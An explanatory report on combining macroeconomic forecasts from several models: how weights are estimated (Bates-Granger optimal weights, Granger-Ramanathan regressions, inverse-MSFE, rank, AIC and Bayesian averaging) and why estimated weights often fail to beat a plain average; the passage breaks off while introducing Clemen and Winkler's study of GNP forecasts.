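# Combining macroeconomic forecasts from several models: how the weights are estimated and whether they hold up later

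## What is a combined forecast, and how is it tested?

A combined forecast is a weighted average of several forecasts of the same quantity. Economists use combined forecasts for output, unemployment, prices and interest rates, where several statistical models usually compete and the most accurate one in one decade may do badly in the next. The practice is now common. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than fifty years of work in *Forecast combinations* and found that nearly 14% of the forecasting papers published in 2021 dealt with combination. Forecasters still disagree about how to set the weights. They can give every model the same weight or calculate weights from each model's past accuracy, but the calculated weights often do no better than equal weights on later data, a finding called the forecast combination puzzle.

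The idea of combining forecasts is usually traced to a 1906 contest at a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors guessed what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. Using the 787 legible entries, the statistician Francis Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, gave the median guess as 1,207 lb and the true weight as 1,198 lb. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's worksheets and found small errors in both figures. The median guess was 1,208 lb and the ox weighed 1,197 lb, exactly the mean of all the entries. But a single contest provides no record of who guesses well, so, as Wallis observes, it cannot be used to calculate weights for the individual guesses.

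Forecasts repeated every month leave a record of their past errors. In the 1960s the econometrician Clive Granger was working with two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, and a simple average of the two was more accurate than either. Granger (2001) recalled that the obvious next step was to ask whether a weighted average would do better still. Bates and Granger examined this in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), using each forecast's past errors to set its weight. Most of the later literature builds on that paper.

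### Weights, errors and a small example

A forecast is a prediction, made at one date, of a quantity's value at a later date. The time between the two dates is the horizon, and horizons of a year or more count as long in this report.

Suppose that at the end of 2026 three models put the average US unemployment rate for 2027 at 4.0%, 4.3% and 4.9%. The numbers are invented, though not far from what economists expect: the median answer in the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) was 4.3%. The three models form the model pool. With equal weights of one third each, the combined forecast is 4.4%. A forecaster who trusts the second model more might give it a weight of one half and the others a quarter each, which yields 4.375%. In general, with forecasts *f*₁ to *f*ₙ and weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the combined forecast is

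*w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ,

and the weights normally add up to one. Granger gives the reason: if no single forecast is too high or too low on average, a combination with such weights will not be either.

Suppose the rate turns out to be 4.5%. The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so the three models have errors of +0.5, +0.2 and −0.4 percentage points, and the equal-weights forecast has an error of only +0.1. It is more accurate than every model in the pool because two of them were too low and one was too high, so their errors partly cancelled. Wang and colleagues point out that errors seldom cancel this neatly, since the models in a pool tend to use similar methods on much the same data and so tend to miss in the same direction. If all three models had forecast less than 4.5%, the average would have been too low as well.

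One year is too little evidence to judge a forecasting method, so tests average its errors over many years. The usual measure is the mean squared forecast error (MSFE), which is the average of the squared errors. Squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling across years. It also gives large errors more weight, so an error of 0.4 counts four times as much as an error of 0.2. *Pooling of Forecasts* (Hendry and Clements, 2002) uses the MSFE to judge when a combination outperforms the individual forecasts. The relative MSFE is one method's MSFE divided by another's. A value of 0.90 means that the first method's average squared error was 10% lower.

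Optimal weights are the weights that would minimise the MSFE if the forecaster knew how large each model's errors tend to be and how closely the errors of different models move together. Forecasters don't know this, so they have to estimate the weights from past data. Any weights calculated from past data are called "estimated weights".

### The models in the pool

Four types of model turn up in almost every pool.

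A random walk forecast sets every future value equal to the latest one. If unemployment is 4.3% today, the forecast for next year is also 4.3%. The method has no coefficients to estimate, so it has no estimation error.

An autoregression predicts a series from its own recent values, using coefficients estimated from past data. Its unemployment forecasts usually start near today's rate and drift back towards the long-run average.

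A vector autoregression does the same for several series at once, predicting each from the recent past of all of them, so interest rates and output can help forecast unemployment. The drawback is that the number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of series. A model with four quarterly series and four past values of each has 68 coefficients, counting the constants.

A factor model condenses many series into a few "factors" that capture their common movements, then uses those factors as predictors. *FRED-MD* (McCracken and Ng, 2015) describes an early example, in which James Stock and Mark Watson reduced 149 US series to a handful of factors.

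### Three successive periods

A fair test of estimated weights needs three consecutive periods of data. For example, with quarterly data starting in 1960 and a one-year forecast horizon, the forecaster might fit the models on data for 1960 to 1984. The forecaster then uses the fitted models to forecast 1985 to 1999, the weight-estimation sample, and estimates the weights from the errors of those forecasts. Finally, the forecaster applies the weights to the models' forecasts for 2000 to 2024, the evaluation sample, and computes the mean squared forecast error (MSFE) for that period.

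The first two stretches have to be separate because a model with many coefficients will closely fit the data used to estimate them, whether or not it can forecast well. A vector autoregression with 68 coefficients would fit the 1960 to 1984 data far better than a random walk, so weights based on that fit would favour it even if it forecast no better. In practice most researchers refit the models as new data arrive, which does no harm as long as each forecast uses only data from before its own date.

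The longer the forecast horizon, the longer it takes before a forecast's error can be used to set weights. The error of a forecast made at the end of 1999 for the end of 2000 is unknown until the outcome appears, so it cannot help set weights in 1999.

Overlap between the last two stretches does more harm, as an example with two models shows. Suppose that over two years model A has errors of +0.2 and −0.2, and model B has errors of −0.6 and +0.6. Weights estimated on those years would be three quarters on A and one quarter on B, which makes the errors cancel and gives an MSFE of zero, against 0.04 for equal weights. In the next two years, A has errors of +0.6 and −0.6, and B has errors of −0.2 and +0.2. The same estimated weights now have an MSFE of 0.16, four times that of equal weights, which is still 0.04. Evaluating the estimated weights on the first two years would make them look perfect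 and miss that they later do worse than a plain average.

The example is extreme, but the bias is general. Weights chosen to minimise the MSFE over some period cannot do worse than equal weights over that same period, because equal weights were among the candidates. Doing better there is therefore no evidence that the chosen weights forecast better. The bias grows with the number of models, since each one adds a weight to adjust. It also arises, less obviously, when a researcher tries ten weighting methods on the evaluation sample and reports only the most accurate. The researcher has then used that sample to choose the method, so its MSFE there is no longer a fair estimate of how the method will do next.

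### Fixed and updated weights

In the timeline above, a forecaster with fixed weights sets them at the end of 1999 and keeps them for 25 years. Forecasters can instead recalculate the weights as outcomes arrive, and two methods are common. With an expanding window, the weights for 2010 use every known error since 1985, and the sample gets longer each year. With a rolling window of, say, fifteen years, the weights for 2010 use only the errors from 1995 to 2009, and each new year replaces the oldest one.

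An expanding window uses more data, so its estimates are steadier. A rolling window drops older data, which helps after a structural break, a lasting change in how a series behaves that can alter which model forecasts best. Both follow the rule about separate periods, since the weights for 2010 may use the outcome for 2009, which the forecaster would have known, but not the outcome for 2010. However, an evaluation of updated weights tests the procedure for setting weights, not whether the particular weights of 1999 would have lasted.

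### The data as they stood at the time

Statistical agencies revise many of their figures, sometimes for years. Econbrowser's post *FT-Booth Survey* (December 2026) gives a recent example. In two surveys taken a few weeks apart, economists forecast similar growth for the US economy, but the later survey implies a higher path for GDP because the government had in the meantime raised its first estimate for the third quarter.

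A test that uses today's figures for 1990 therefore gives the models information that nobody had in 1990. To avoid this, researchers use vintages, which are copies of a data set as it stood on a given date. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis maintains FRED-MD, a free database of well over a hundred monthly US series that is the standard source for large pools of models. The bank's *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page offers FRED-MD vintages back to August 1999. McCracken and Ng (2021), in *FRED-QD*, describe the quarterly companion, which has 248 series and a new vintage on the last business day of each month. They keep the old vintages so that a researcher with a new method can rerun an earlier study on the same data and attribute any difference in results to the method.

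Vintages also show which values were missing when a forecast was made, a problem that tests on complete, revised data leave out. In the July 2019 vintage of FRED-QD, 41 series had no value for the quarter that had just ended. That number fell to 18 in August and zero in September. Government shutdowns create more gaps. The one that began in December 2018 left 87 values missing from the January 2019 vintage, about twice the usual number, and after the shutdown of autumn 2025 the Philadelphia Fed had to interpolate the unemployment rate for October.

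How much this matters depends on the series. Market interest rates are final when published and the unemployment rate is revised little, but GDP can be revised a lot. Researchers testing GDP forecasts also have to choose whether to compare them with the first release or a later figure.

Survey forecasts avoid half of the difficulty, because respondents could use only what was available when they answered. The main source is the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), a name shared by two quarterly surveys of economists. The American survey began in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run it since 1990, according to the bank's *Survey of Professional Forecasters* page. The European Central Bank started its own in January 1999. It collects forecasts of euro area inflation, growth and unemployment one year ahead, two years ahead and further out, according to the ECB's *Background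 on the survey of professional forecasters*.

### What "beats single models" can mean

Whether a combined forecast beats a single model depends on which single model it is compared with. The table gives invented results for a pool of three models (an autoregression, a vector autoregression and a factor model), with a random walk as an outside benchmark. The combined forecast has an MSFE of 0.50 in the evaluation sample. The vector autoregression was the most accurate of the three models in the weight-estimation sample.

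| Comparator | In the example | Its MSFE | Relative MSFE of the combined forecast | Could a forecaster have used it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple benchmark | Random walk | 0.65 | 0.77 | Yes |
| Average member | Mean MSFE of the three models | 0.60 | 0.83 | Only by picking a model at random |
| Member that looked best beforehand | Vector autoregression | 0.75 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Member that proved best in hindsight | Factor model | 0.45 | 1.11 | No |

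The same forecast wins by a third against one comparator and loses by 11% against another.

The average member is the easiest benchmark to beat, and a plain average of the forecasts can never do worse than it in squared error. The squared error of a plain average equals the average squared error of the members minus the spread of their forecasts around that average, and the spread is never negative. In the unemployment example, the members' squared errors average 0.15 and the spread (the mean squared distance from 4.4) is 0.14, so the combined forecast's squared error is 0.01. Armstrong, in *Combining Forecasts*, draws on 30 comparisons in which equal weights reduced error relative to the typical individual forecast. The size of such a reduction is informative, but its direction was almost certain in advance. The median has a similar built-in advantage. As *On the efficacy of the wisdom of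 crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) notes, it is always closer to the truth than the half of the forecasts that lie on the opposite side of it from the truth.

A simple benchmark is a harder test than it sounds, because the average member of a combination may fail it. In *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, Stock and Watson (2004) found that forecasts built on individual predictors did worse on average than an autoregression, while combinations of them often did better. Combining made a pool of mostly poor forecasts useful, which a comparison with the average member alone would not have shown.

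For someone deciding whether to combine forecasts, the most relevant comparison is with the single model that had the best record beforehand, since that is the model they would naturally use instead. Timmermann reports in *Forecast Combinations* that combinations have frequently beaten the model chosen this way on average. Choosing by past record is risky because a good record may not last, as with the vector autoregression in the table.

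Nobody can choose the hindsight winner in advance, so a combined forecast that falls a little short of it may still have been the best choice available. In Galton's ox-weighing contest, the average of the crowd only tied with the hindsight winner, the one competitor who wrote down 1,197 lb, but Galton could not have known beforehand from the 787 cards which competitor to trust. Beating the hindsight winner is possible, because errors can cancel, and it is strong evidence for combining when it happens over many years. The significance of beating the "best" forecast therefore depends on when that forecast was identified. Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann (2010), in *Forecast Combinations*, found that a plain average of survey forecasts beat "the best model-based forecasts" for most variables and horizons. This is considerably stronger evidence for averaging if the models were ranked after the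 outcomes were known than if they were ranked before.

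## How are the weights calculated from an initial sample?

To improve on equal weights, a forecaster can use only the models' past record. Most methods use the size of each model's errors, and some also use the correlation between different models' errors. This correlation matters as much as the size of the errors, because combining forecasts helps only to the extent that they differ.

### Why combining reduces error

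*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) gives a short proof of the rule that the squared error of a plain average is its members' average squared error minus the spread of their forecasts. Call the outcome *y*, the forecasts *f*₁ to *f*ₙ and their average *f̄*. Each model's error is the error of the average minus the model's own distance from the average:

*y* − *f*ᵢ = (*y* − *f̄*) − (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*).

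Square both sides and average over the models. The cross-product drops out, because deviations from an average sum to zero, and the rest rearranges to

(*y* − *f̄*)² = average of (*y* − *f*ᵢ)² − average of (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)².

Krogh and Vedelsby published this result, the ambiguity decomposition, in 1994. It holds for every single outcome and assumes nothing about the models.

*Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves that the same is true of a weighted average, provided that both terms on the right use the same weights. For example, if the three unemployment forecasts of 4.0%, 4.3% and 4.9% have weights of a quarter, a half and a quarter, and the outcome is 4.5%, the members' weighted squared error is 0.1225 and the weighted spread is 0.1069. The difference is 0.0156, the square of the combined forecast's error of 0.125. The algebra requires only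 that the weights sum to one. But if some weights are negative, the spread can be negative too, and the combined forecast's squared error can then exceed the weighted average of its members' squared errors.

*Forecast with Forecasts* (2020) concludes that, of two combinations whose members are equally accurate, the one with more diverse forecasts has the lower error. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) points out that more diversity doesn't guarantee a lower error without equal accuracy, and gives a case where the spread more than triples while the squared error grows more than fortyfold. In the unemployment example, if the third model had forecast 6.0% instead of 4.9%, the spread under equal weights would have risen from 0.14 to 0.78, and the squared error of the average would have risen from 0.01 to 0.07, because the new forecast is so far from the outcome.

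Disagreement between forecasts is useful when it comes from different information. Bates and Granger argued in *The Combination of Forecasts* that a forecast discarded as second best nearly always contains information that the better one lacks. It may use variables that the other model leaves out or assume a different relationship between the variables. They warned that when forecasts differ in that assumption, combining them does not always beat the better forecast.

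### The optimal weight for two models

Suppose models A and B are both unbiased, so their errors average zero over time. The standard deviation of the errors is 1.0 percentage point for A and 1.2 for B. An unbiased model's MSFE is the variance of its errors, so the MSFE is 1.00 for A and 1.44 for B. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the covariance is 0.5 × 1.0 × 1.2 = 0.60.

Give A the weight *w* and B the weight 1 − *w*. The combined error is then *w* times A's error plus 1 − *w* times B's, and squaring and averaging it gives

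MSFE = *w*²*s*₁² + (1 − *w*)²*s*₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*s*₁₂,

where *s*₁² and *s*₂² are the error variances of A and B and *s*₁₂ is the covariance. Plotted against *w*, this is a U-shaped curve. Its slope is zero at the lowest point, where

*w* = (*s*₂² − *s*₁₂) / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*s*₁₂).

This is Bates and Granger's optimal weight. Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger’s Contributions to Forecasting*, also gives the MSFE at that weight as *s*₁²*s*₂²(1 − *r*²) divided by the same denominator, where *r* is the correlation.

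In the example, the weight on A is 0.84/1.24, or about 0.68, and the combined forecast has an MSFE of 0.87, compared with 0.91 for equal weights and 1.00 for A alone. Adding a clearly worse model therefore cuts the average squared error by 13%, and equal weights achieve most of that reduction without any estimation. The table repeats the calculation for other correlations.

| Correlation of errors | Optimal weight on A | MSFE, optimal weights | MSFE, equal weights | MSFE, A alone |
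|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.997 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 1.15 | 1.00 |

At a correlation of 0.8, equal weights give an MSFE 9% higher than A's, and the optimal weights give one only 0.3% lower. Equal weights do worse than at a correlation of 0.5 because the average spread in the decomposition falls from 0.31 to 0.13, while the two models' average MSFE is 1.22 whatever the correlation. Equal weights beat A only if the spread is more than 0.22, which requires a correlation below 0.65.

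The optimal weight can also be written as

*w* = ½ + (*s*₂² − *s*₁²) / 2*D*,

where *D* is the average squared gap between the two forecasts, equal to *s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*s*₁₂. Two equally accurate models should therefore have equal weights at any correlation short of one. In that case, Clements shows, the combined MSFE is (1 + *r*)/2 times that of either model, a gain of 25% at a correlation of 0.5 and 10% at 0.8. When the models differ in accuracy, a higher correlation shrinks *D* and moves the weight further from a half. It also makes the weight very sensitive to small mistakes in the estimated variances.

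Economists' forecast errors are usually highly correlated. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, compared 1,229 pairs of forecasters of real GDP in the American SPF from 1980 onwards. Only one pair had negatively correlated errors, few pairs had a correlation below 0.4, and the most common values were close to one. Part of the correlation comes from shocks that nobody could have forecast, which push every error the same way. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights*, used SPF data for 1968 to 2019 and tried to remove such shocks by comparing each forecast with the prediction of a simple autoregression instead of the outcome. The correlations were somewhat lower but still positive for every pair. The two forecasters in a pair also tended to have similar error variances, usually closer than those of A and B, and similar variances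 favour equal weights.

### Negative weights

In the last row of the table, B has a weight of −0.29. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that, with two models, this happens when the correlation exceeds the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, here 1.0/1.2, or 0.83. Beyond that point, B tends to miss in the same direction as A, but by more. If B's forecast is higher than A's, both are probably too high, so the best forecast is a little below A's, which a negative weight on B produces.

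Negative weights can also correct for information that several forecasters share. Clements describes an argument for this that Granger made in 1989. Suppose that public data point to growth of 2.0%, and that two forecasters each have private news, one piece adding 0.6 points and the other 0.4. They forecast 2.6% and 2.4%, while someone with all the information would forecast 3.0%. The average of the two forecasts, 2.5%, includes only half of each piece of private news. Adding the two forecasts and subtracting the public forecast of 2.0% gives the full 3.0%. The weights are 1, 1 and −1, which still sum to one. This works only if the pool includes the public forecast, and few real pools separate public from private information so clearly.

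Bates and Granger's own data also produce a negative weight, but for a different reason. They forecast an index of British gas, electricity and water output for 1950 to 1965 with a linear trend, which adds the same amount each year, and an exponential trend, which adds the same percentage. Clements reports a later re-analysis in which the squared errors sum to 263.3 for the linear trend and 84.4 for the exponential one. A weight of 0.16 on the linear trend lowers the sum to 78.8. Equal weights would have given about 110, well above the exponential trend alone.

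The combination worked largely because the linear trend was usually too low and the exponential trend usually too high. When the re-analysis corrected each forecast by adding the average of its own past errors, the exponential trend alone had a sum of 77.0, lower than the combination's. Combining the corrected forecasts gave an optimal weight of −0.22 on the linear trend and a sum of 72.6. Both sets of weights used the errors of all sixteen years, so nobody could have applied them at the time. The example still shows that a gain from combining can come from biases that a forecaster could have removed more directly.

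### More than two models

With *N* models the forecaster arranges the error variances and covariances in a square table, the covariance matrix **S**. The variances are on the diagonal, and the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the covariance between the errors of models *i* and *j*. The optimal weights are

**w** = **S**⁻¹**1** / (**1**′**S**⁻¹**1**),

where **S**⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix and **1** is a column of *N* ones. In words, the forecaster inverts the matrix, adds up each row of the inverse and divides the row totals by their sum, so that the weights add to one. The MSFE of the combination is 1/(**1**′**S**⁻¹**1**), the reciprocal of that sum.

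For models A and B at a correlation of 0.5, the rows of **S** are (1.00, 0.60) and (0.60, 1.44). The rows of its inverse add up to 0.778 and 0.370, which total 1.148. Dividing each row sum by this total gives weights of 0.68 and 0.32, and the reciprocal of the total is 0.87, the same answers as before.

Claeskens and colleagues prove that the optimal combination never has a larger error variance than the best single model, since one option is to put all the weight on that model. The proof assumes that the forecaster knows **S**.

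Elliott shows that equal weights are optimal exactly when every row of **S** has the same sum. This is true when all the variances are equal and all the covariances are equal, but it can also be true when the covariances differ. For example, four equally accurate models might form two pairs, with the same high correlation within each pair and the same low correlation between models from different pairs.

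The forecaster replaces the unknown entries of **S** with averages from the weight-estimation sample. The estimated variance of A is its average squared error over those years, and the estimated covariance is the average product of A's and B's errors. The resulting weights minimise the MSFE in that sample, but they are only estimates of the optimal weights. They approach the optimal weights as the sample grows, provided that the variances and covariances stay constant.

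### Granger and Ramanathan's three regressions

Granger and Ramanathan (1984) treated the choice of weights as a regression problem in *Improved methods of combining forecasts*, published fifteen years after Bates and Granger's paper. The forecaster regresses past outcomes on the models' past forecasts and uses the coefficients as weights. Granger and Ramanathan compared three versions of this regression.

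The most restrictive regression has no constant and forces the coefficients to sum to one. It gives the same weights as the matrix formula with sample estimates. For two models, the forecaster can regress B's errors on A's forecast minus B's, and the slope is the weight on A. In the example, the slope is again 0.84/1.24.

Another version also omits the constant but doesn't require the weights to sum to one. The forecasts can then be scaled up or down overall, which helps if the models understate or exaggerate movements. However, if the weights don't sum to one, the combined forecast can be biased even when the individual forecasts are unbiased.

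The most flexible version of the regression adds a constant and leaves the coefficients unrestricted. The constant removes average bias. If every model in the pool forecasts 0.3 points too low on average, any combination with weights that sum to one will also be 0.3 points too low on average, and the constant adds the 0.3 back. The unrestricted coefficients correct forecasts that vary too much. Suppose growth averages 3% after a model forecasts 4%, and 1% after it forecasts zero. The regression then has a constant of 1 and a coefficient of 0.5, so the adjusted forecasts match those averages.

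Granger and Ramanathan recommended this last version. In their test on forecasts of quarterly hog prices, it did better than weights constrained to sum to one, both within the sample used to fit the regressions and outside it. The most flexible regression necessarily fits best within the sample, so only the result outside it is evidence for the method, and that result covers a single agricultural price.

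Clements points out that restricting the weights to sum to one is justified if each forecast is efficient, meaning that a regression of outcomes on that forecast alone has a constant of zero and a slope of one. A forecaster can check this beforehand. Wang and colleagues list further problems that other researchers have raised with the unrestricted regression: errors may be correlated over time, a trend in the series may distort the regression, and the forecasts may be so similar that the regression cannot separate their effects. In the last case, two nearly identical models can receive large weights of opposite sign, say 3.1 and −2.2, although neither weight is warranted.

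A common remedy is to require that the weights be non-negative and sum to one. No simple formula gives these weights, but a computer can quickly find the ones that minimize the MSFE under both conditions. For A and B at a correlation of 0.9, the weights of 1.29 and −0.29 become 1 and 0. The constraint often drops models entirely in this way, and Wang and colleagues note that it is a special case of the LASSO, a regression method that sets some coefficients to zero. It also restores the guarantee from the decomposition that the combined forecast's squared error cannot exceed the weighted average of its members' squared errors. When a negative weight really is optimal, however, the constraint makes the combined forecast less accurate. In this example, it raises the MSFE from 0.98 to 1.00.

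### Weights based on each model's own accuracy

Correlations are hard to estimate when the forecasts are similar and the sample is short. Bates and Granger's simplest proposal ignores them and gives each model a weight in inverse proportion to its past MSFE:

*w*ᵢ = (1/MSFEᵢ) / (1/MSFE₁ + … + 1/MSFEₙ).

For A and B, the inverse MSFEs are 1/1.00 = 1 and 1/1.44 = 0.694, so A's weight is 1/1.694, or 0.59, and B's is 0.41. These weights are optimal when the errors are uncorrelated, as in the top row of the table, but they stay the same at every correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, the combined forecast's MSFE is 0.88, against 0.87 with the optimal weights and 0.91 with equal weights, so ignoring the correlation raises the MSFE only slightly. At 0.8 it is 1.05, which is better than equal weights but worse than using A alone.

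Inverse-MSFE weights are always positive and rarely extreme. Claeskens and colleagues derive an upper limit on how far the MSFE from these weights can exceed the MSFE from the optimal weights. For two models, the combined MSFE is at most 1/(1 − *r*²) times the optimum, or 2.8 times when the correlation *r* is 0.8. In the example it is only 6% above the optimum, because A and B do not differ much in accuracy. It can be far above the optimum only when the correlation is high and the models differ greatly in accuracy.

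Forecasters can adjust how strongly the weights depend on past accuracy. Wang and colleagues describe a version from Stock and Watson in which each weight is inversely proportional to the model's MSFE raised to a power *k*. The weights are equal when *k* is zero and are the ordinary inverse-MSFE weights when *k* is one. With *k* = 2 the weight on A becomes 0.67, and it approaches one as *k* increases further. The forecaster has to choose *k*, and trying many values on the evaluation sample would reintroduce the bias that separate samples are meant to prevent.

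Bates and Granger also considered that a model's accuracy might change. One of their procedures discounts old errors so that recent ones count for more. With a discount factor of 0.95 a quarter, an error from five years ago counts about 36% as much as the latest one. Suppose A's average squared error was 0.5 in the first half of the sample and 1.5 in the second, while B's was 1.44 throughout. Without discounting, A still has an average of 1.00 and a weight of 0.59. If the second half counts three times as much, A's average rises to 1.25 and its weight drops to 0.54.

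Instead of discounting older errors, a forecaster can use only the latest ones, or can average the new weights with the previous ones so that they change gradually. The recent-errors and discounting methods can be applied to the full covariance matrix as well as to the simple inverse-MSFE formula, which gives five procedures in all. Discounting leaves fewer effective observations and so makes the weights noisier. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much the models' relative accuracy changes.

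Rank weights use even less of the record. The forecaster sorts the models by past MSFE and makes each weight proportional to one divided by the model's rank. Two models get 0.67 and 0.33, and three get 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. In the running example, 0.67 is, by coincidence, almost exactly the optimal weight on A at a correlation of 0.5. If B's standard deviation had been 1.01 instead of 1.2, the optimal weight would have been close to a half, but the rank weight would still have been 0.67. Elliott criticizes the scheme, which Aiolfi and Timmermann proposed in 2006, because the weights decline steeply even when the models are about equally good. The advantage of rank weights is that they are less sensitive to outliers. One enormous error in a crisis quarter can multiply a model's MSFE, but it can at most move the model to last place.

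### Weights based on how well the models fit

Information-criterion weights do not need a record of past forecasts at all. The forecaster calculates them from how well each model fits the data used to estimate its coefficients, with a penalty for the number of coefficients. The best-known measure is Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which equals twice the number of coefficients minus twice the logarithm of the likelihood, where the likelihood is the probability of the observed data according to the fitted model. Lower values are better. If Δᵢ is the difference between model *i*'s AIC and the lowest in the pool, then

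*w*ᵢ = exp(−Δᵢ/2) / [exp(−Δ₁/2) + … + exp(−Δₙ/2)].

With two models, a difference of 2 gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and a difference of 10 gives 0.993 and 0.007. Some users interpret each weight as the probability that the model, of those in the pool, best approximates the process that generated the data.

Differences of that size are easy to reach. If A and B have the same number of coefficients and normally distributed errors, and their fitted errors over 60 quarters have standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.2, the difference in AIC is 60 × ln(1.44), or about 22, and B's AIC weight is about 0.00002. But if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, B's weight in the most accurate combination is 0.32. The AIC measures how much better one model fits than another, whereas the optimal weight depends on whether the worse model can offset some of the better one's errors. The difference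 in AIC grows with the length of the sample, so more data move B's AIC weight even further from the optimal weight.

The scheme also requires all the models to explain the same data and have a likelihood, which rules out survey forecasts. Its penalty corrects for the tendency of larger models to fit their own data well, but it uses a formula and doesn't check any actual forecasts.

Bayesian model averaging weights each model by its probability given the data. The forecaster first assigns each model a prior probability, a judgement made before seeing the data. The weight is proportional to this prior multiplied by the probability of the data under the model. If there are two models, A and B, and the data are three times as probable under A as under B, equal priors give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Priors of 0.2 on A and 0.8 on B give weights of 0.43 and 0.57.

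To calculate the probability of the data under a model, the forecaster averages over all the values its coefficients might take, weighted by a second prior on those coefficients. A model with many coefficients spreads its probability over many possible data sets, so this averaging penalises complexity without a separate term. Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, prefers Bayesian averaging to the alternatives but warns that its weights are typically quite sensitive to the priors, and that this sensitivity does not vanish as the sample grows. Like AIC weights, Bayesian weights normally concentrate on a single model as data accumulate, even when a mixture would forecast better.

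Other Bayesian methods use the record of forecasts directly. Wang and colleagues describe one that Bunn proposed in 1975, in which a model's weight is the probability that it will be the most accurate next time. If model A was closer to the outcome in 36 of 60 quarters, the raw estimate is 0.60. A forecaster who starts with a prior of equal weights, and counts it as 20 extra quarters in which each model was closer 10 times, would use 46/80, or 0.575. The prior is useful when the record is short, because it stops a few lucky quarters from dominating the estimate. However, the method ignores the size of the errors, so a model that is usually slightly more accurate but sometimes misses badly can have a high weight.

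These methods are not hard to apply. The *Forecast Averaging* help page for EViews, a commercial econometrics program, lists the simple mean, least squares, inverse mean squared error, ranks, AIC weights and an approximate form of Bayesian averaging. The program mostly keeps the weights constant over the forecast period.

### How the number of estimates grows

The schemes differ mainly in how much they require from the past record. The table compares them for a pool of ten models.

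| Weights | Calculated from | What they ignore | Estimates for ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Nothing | The whole record | 0 |
| Estimated optimal weights | Error variances and covariances | Lasting bias, unless corrected first | 9 free weights, from 55 variances and covariances |
| Regression with a constant | Outcomes and forecasts | Changes over time | 11 coefficients |
| Non-negative, summing to one | Error variances and covariances | Gains from negative weights | Up to 9 free weights |
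| Inverse-MSFE | Each model's MSFE | Correlations | 10 |
| Discounted inverse-MSFE | Each model's recent MSFE | Correlations and most of the distant past | 10, and a discount factor |
| Rank | The order of the MSFEs | Correlations and the size of the differences | 10 |
| AIC | Fit and number of coefficients | Past forecast errors | 10 |
| Bayesian model averaging | Probability of the data under each model | How well errors offset each other | 10, and the priors |

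The covariance matrix has *N*(*N* + 1)/2 distinct entries: 3 for two models, 55 for ten, 210 for twenty and 1,275 for fifty. Inverse-MSFE weights need only *N* numbers. Elliott and Liao emphasise that the optimal weights can be estimated by an ordinary regression with only *N* − 1 free coefficients. This is the same calculation as deriving the weights from the covariance matrix, so each coefficient still depends on the whole matrix.

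Fifteen years of quarterly forecasts provide 60 errors for each model, whether the pool has two models or fifty. With more than 60 models, the estimated error covariance matrix has no inverse and the formula for the weights fails. The regression then has more coefficients than observations, so many different sets of weights can fit the past perfectly, and there is no way to choose between them from the data. The weights become unreliable well before that point, because with forty or fifty models the inverse exists but depends heavily on chance patterns in the errors.

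Forecasters can reduce the number of weights they need to estimate by condensing the pool of forecasts first. Wang and colleagues describe a method that sorts the models into a few groups with similar past accuracy, averages the forecasts within each group and estimates weights only for the group averages. Fifty models in four groups then require three free weights instead of 49. Another method extracts a few common factors from the forecasts, much as a factor model does with economic series, and regresses the outcome on those factors. Both methods assume that differences within a group, or outside the common factors, matter little.

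Forecasters increasingly combine whole probability distributions as well as single-number forecasts. The usual method takes a weighted average of the models' probabilities for each possible outcome, and Bayesian model averaging uses the models' posterior probabilities as the weights. The mean of the combined distribution is the weighted average of the models' means. Its variance is the weighted average of their variances plus the weighted variance of their means, so disagreement between models makes the combined forecast less certain. If two models forecast unemployment of 4% and 5%, each with a variance of 1.0, equal weights produce a mean of 4.5% and a variance of 1.25. The MSFE measures only the error of the mean, so researchers often choose weights that maximise the average logarithm of the probability density given to past outcomes. They also check calibration, which means that outcomes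 given a 20% chance should happen about 20% of the time.

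## Do estimated weights beat a plain average on later data?

Estimated weights usually do not beat a plain average on later data, or not by enough to rely on. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, catalogued more than 200 publications and found near-unanimous evidence that combining improves accuracy. More elaborate ways of setting weights did less well, and in many of the studies the plain average was the most accurate method or close to it. Clemen left later researchers to explain why the plain average works so well and when other methods work better.

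Clemen meant the review as a catalogue and did not count how often each method did better, so its conclusion about weights depends on a few larger comparisons. In 1974 Paul Newbold and Granger found that weights calculated from estimated correlations performed poorly, and advised forecasters to ignore the correlations. In the M-competition of 1982, Spyros Makridakis and colleagues applied many methods to 1,001 economic series and combined them using a plain average and a weighted average. Both did well against the individual methods, and the plain average did better than the weighted one.

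### Four forecasters of US output

Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, ran one of the most detailed early tests. They used forecasts of US gross national product (GNP, then the usual measure of output) from four econometric models. Three belonged to the commercial forecasters Wharton Econometrics, Chase Econometrics and Data Resources, and the fourth to the government's Bureau of Economic Analysis. The data cover nominal and real growth from 1971 to 1982, one to four quarters ahead. A four-quarter forecast here is for growth in the single quarter a year away, not over the whole year.

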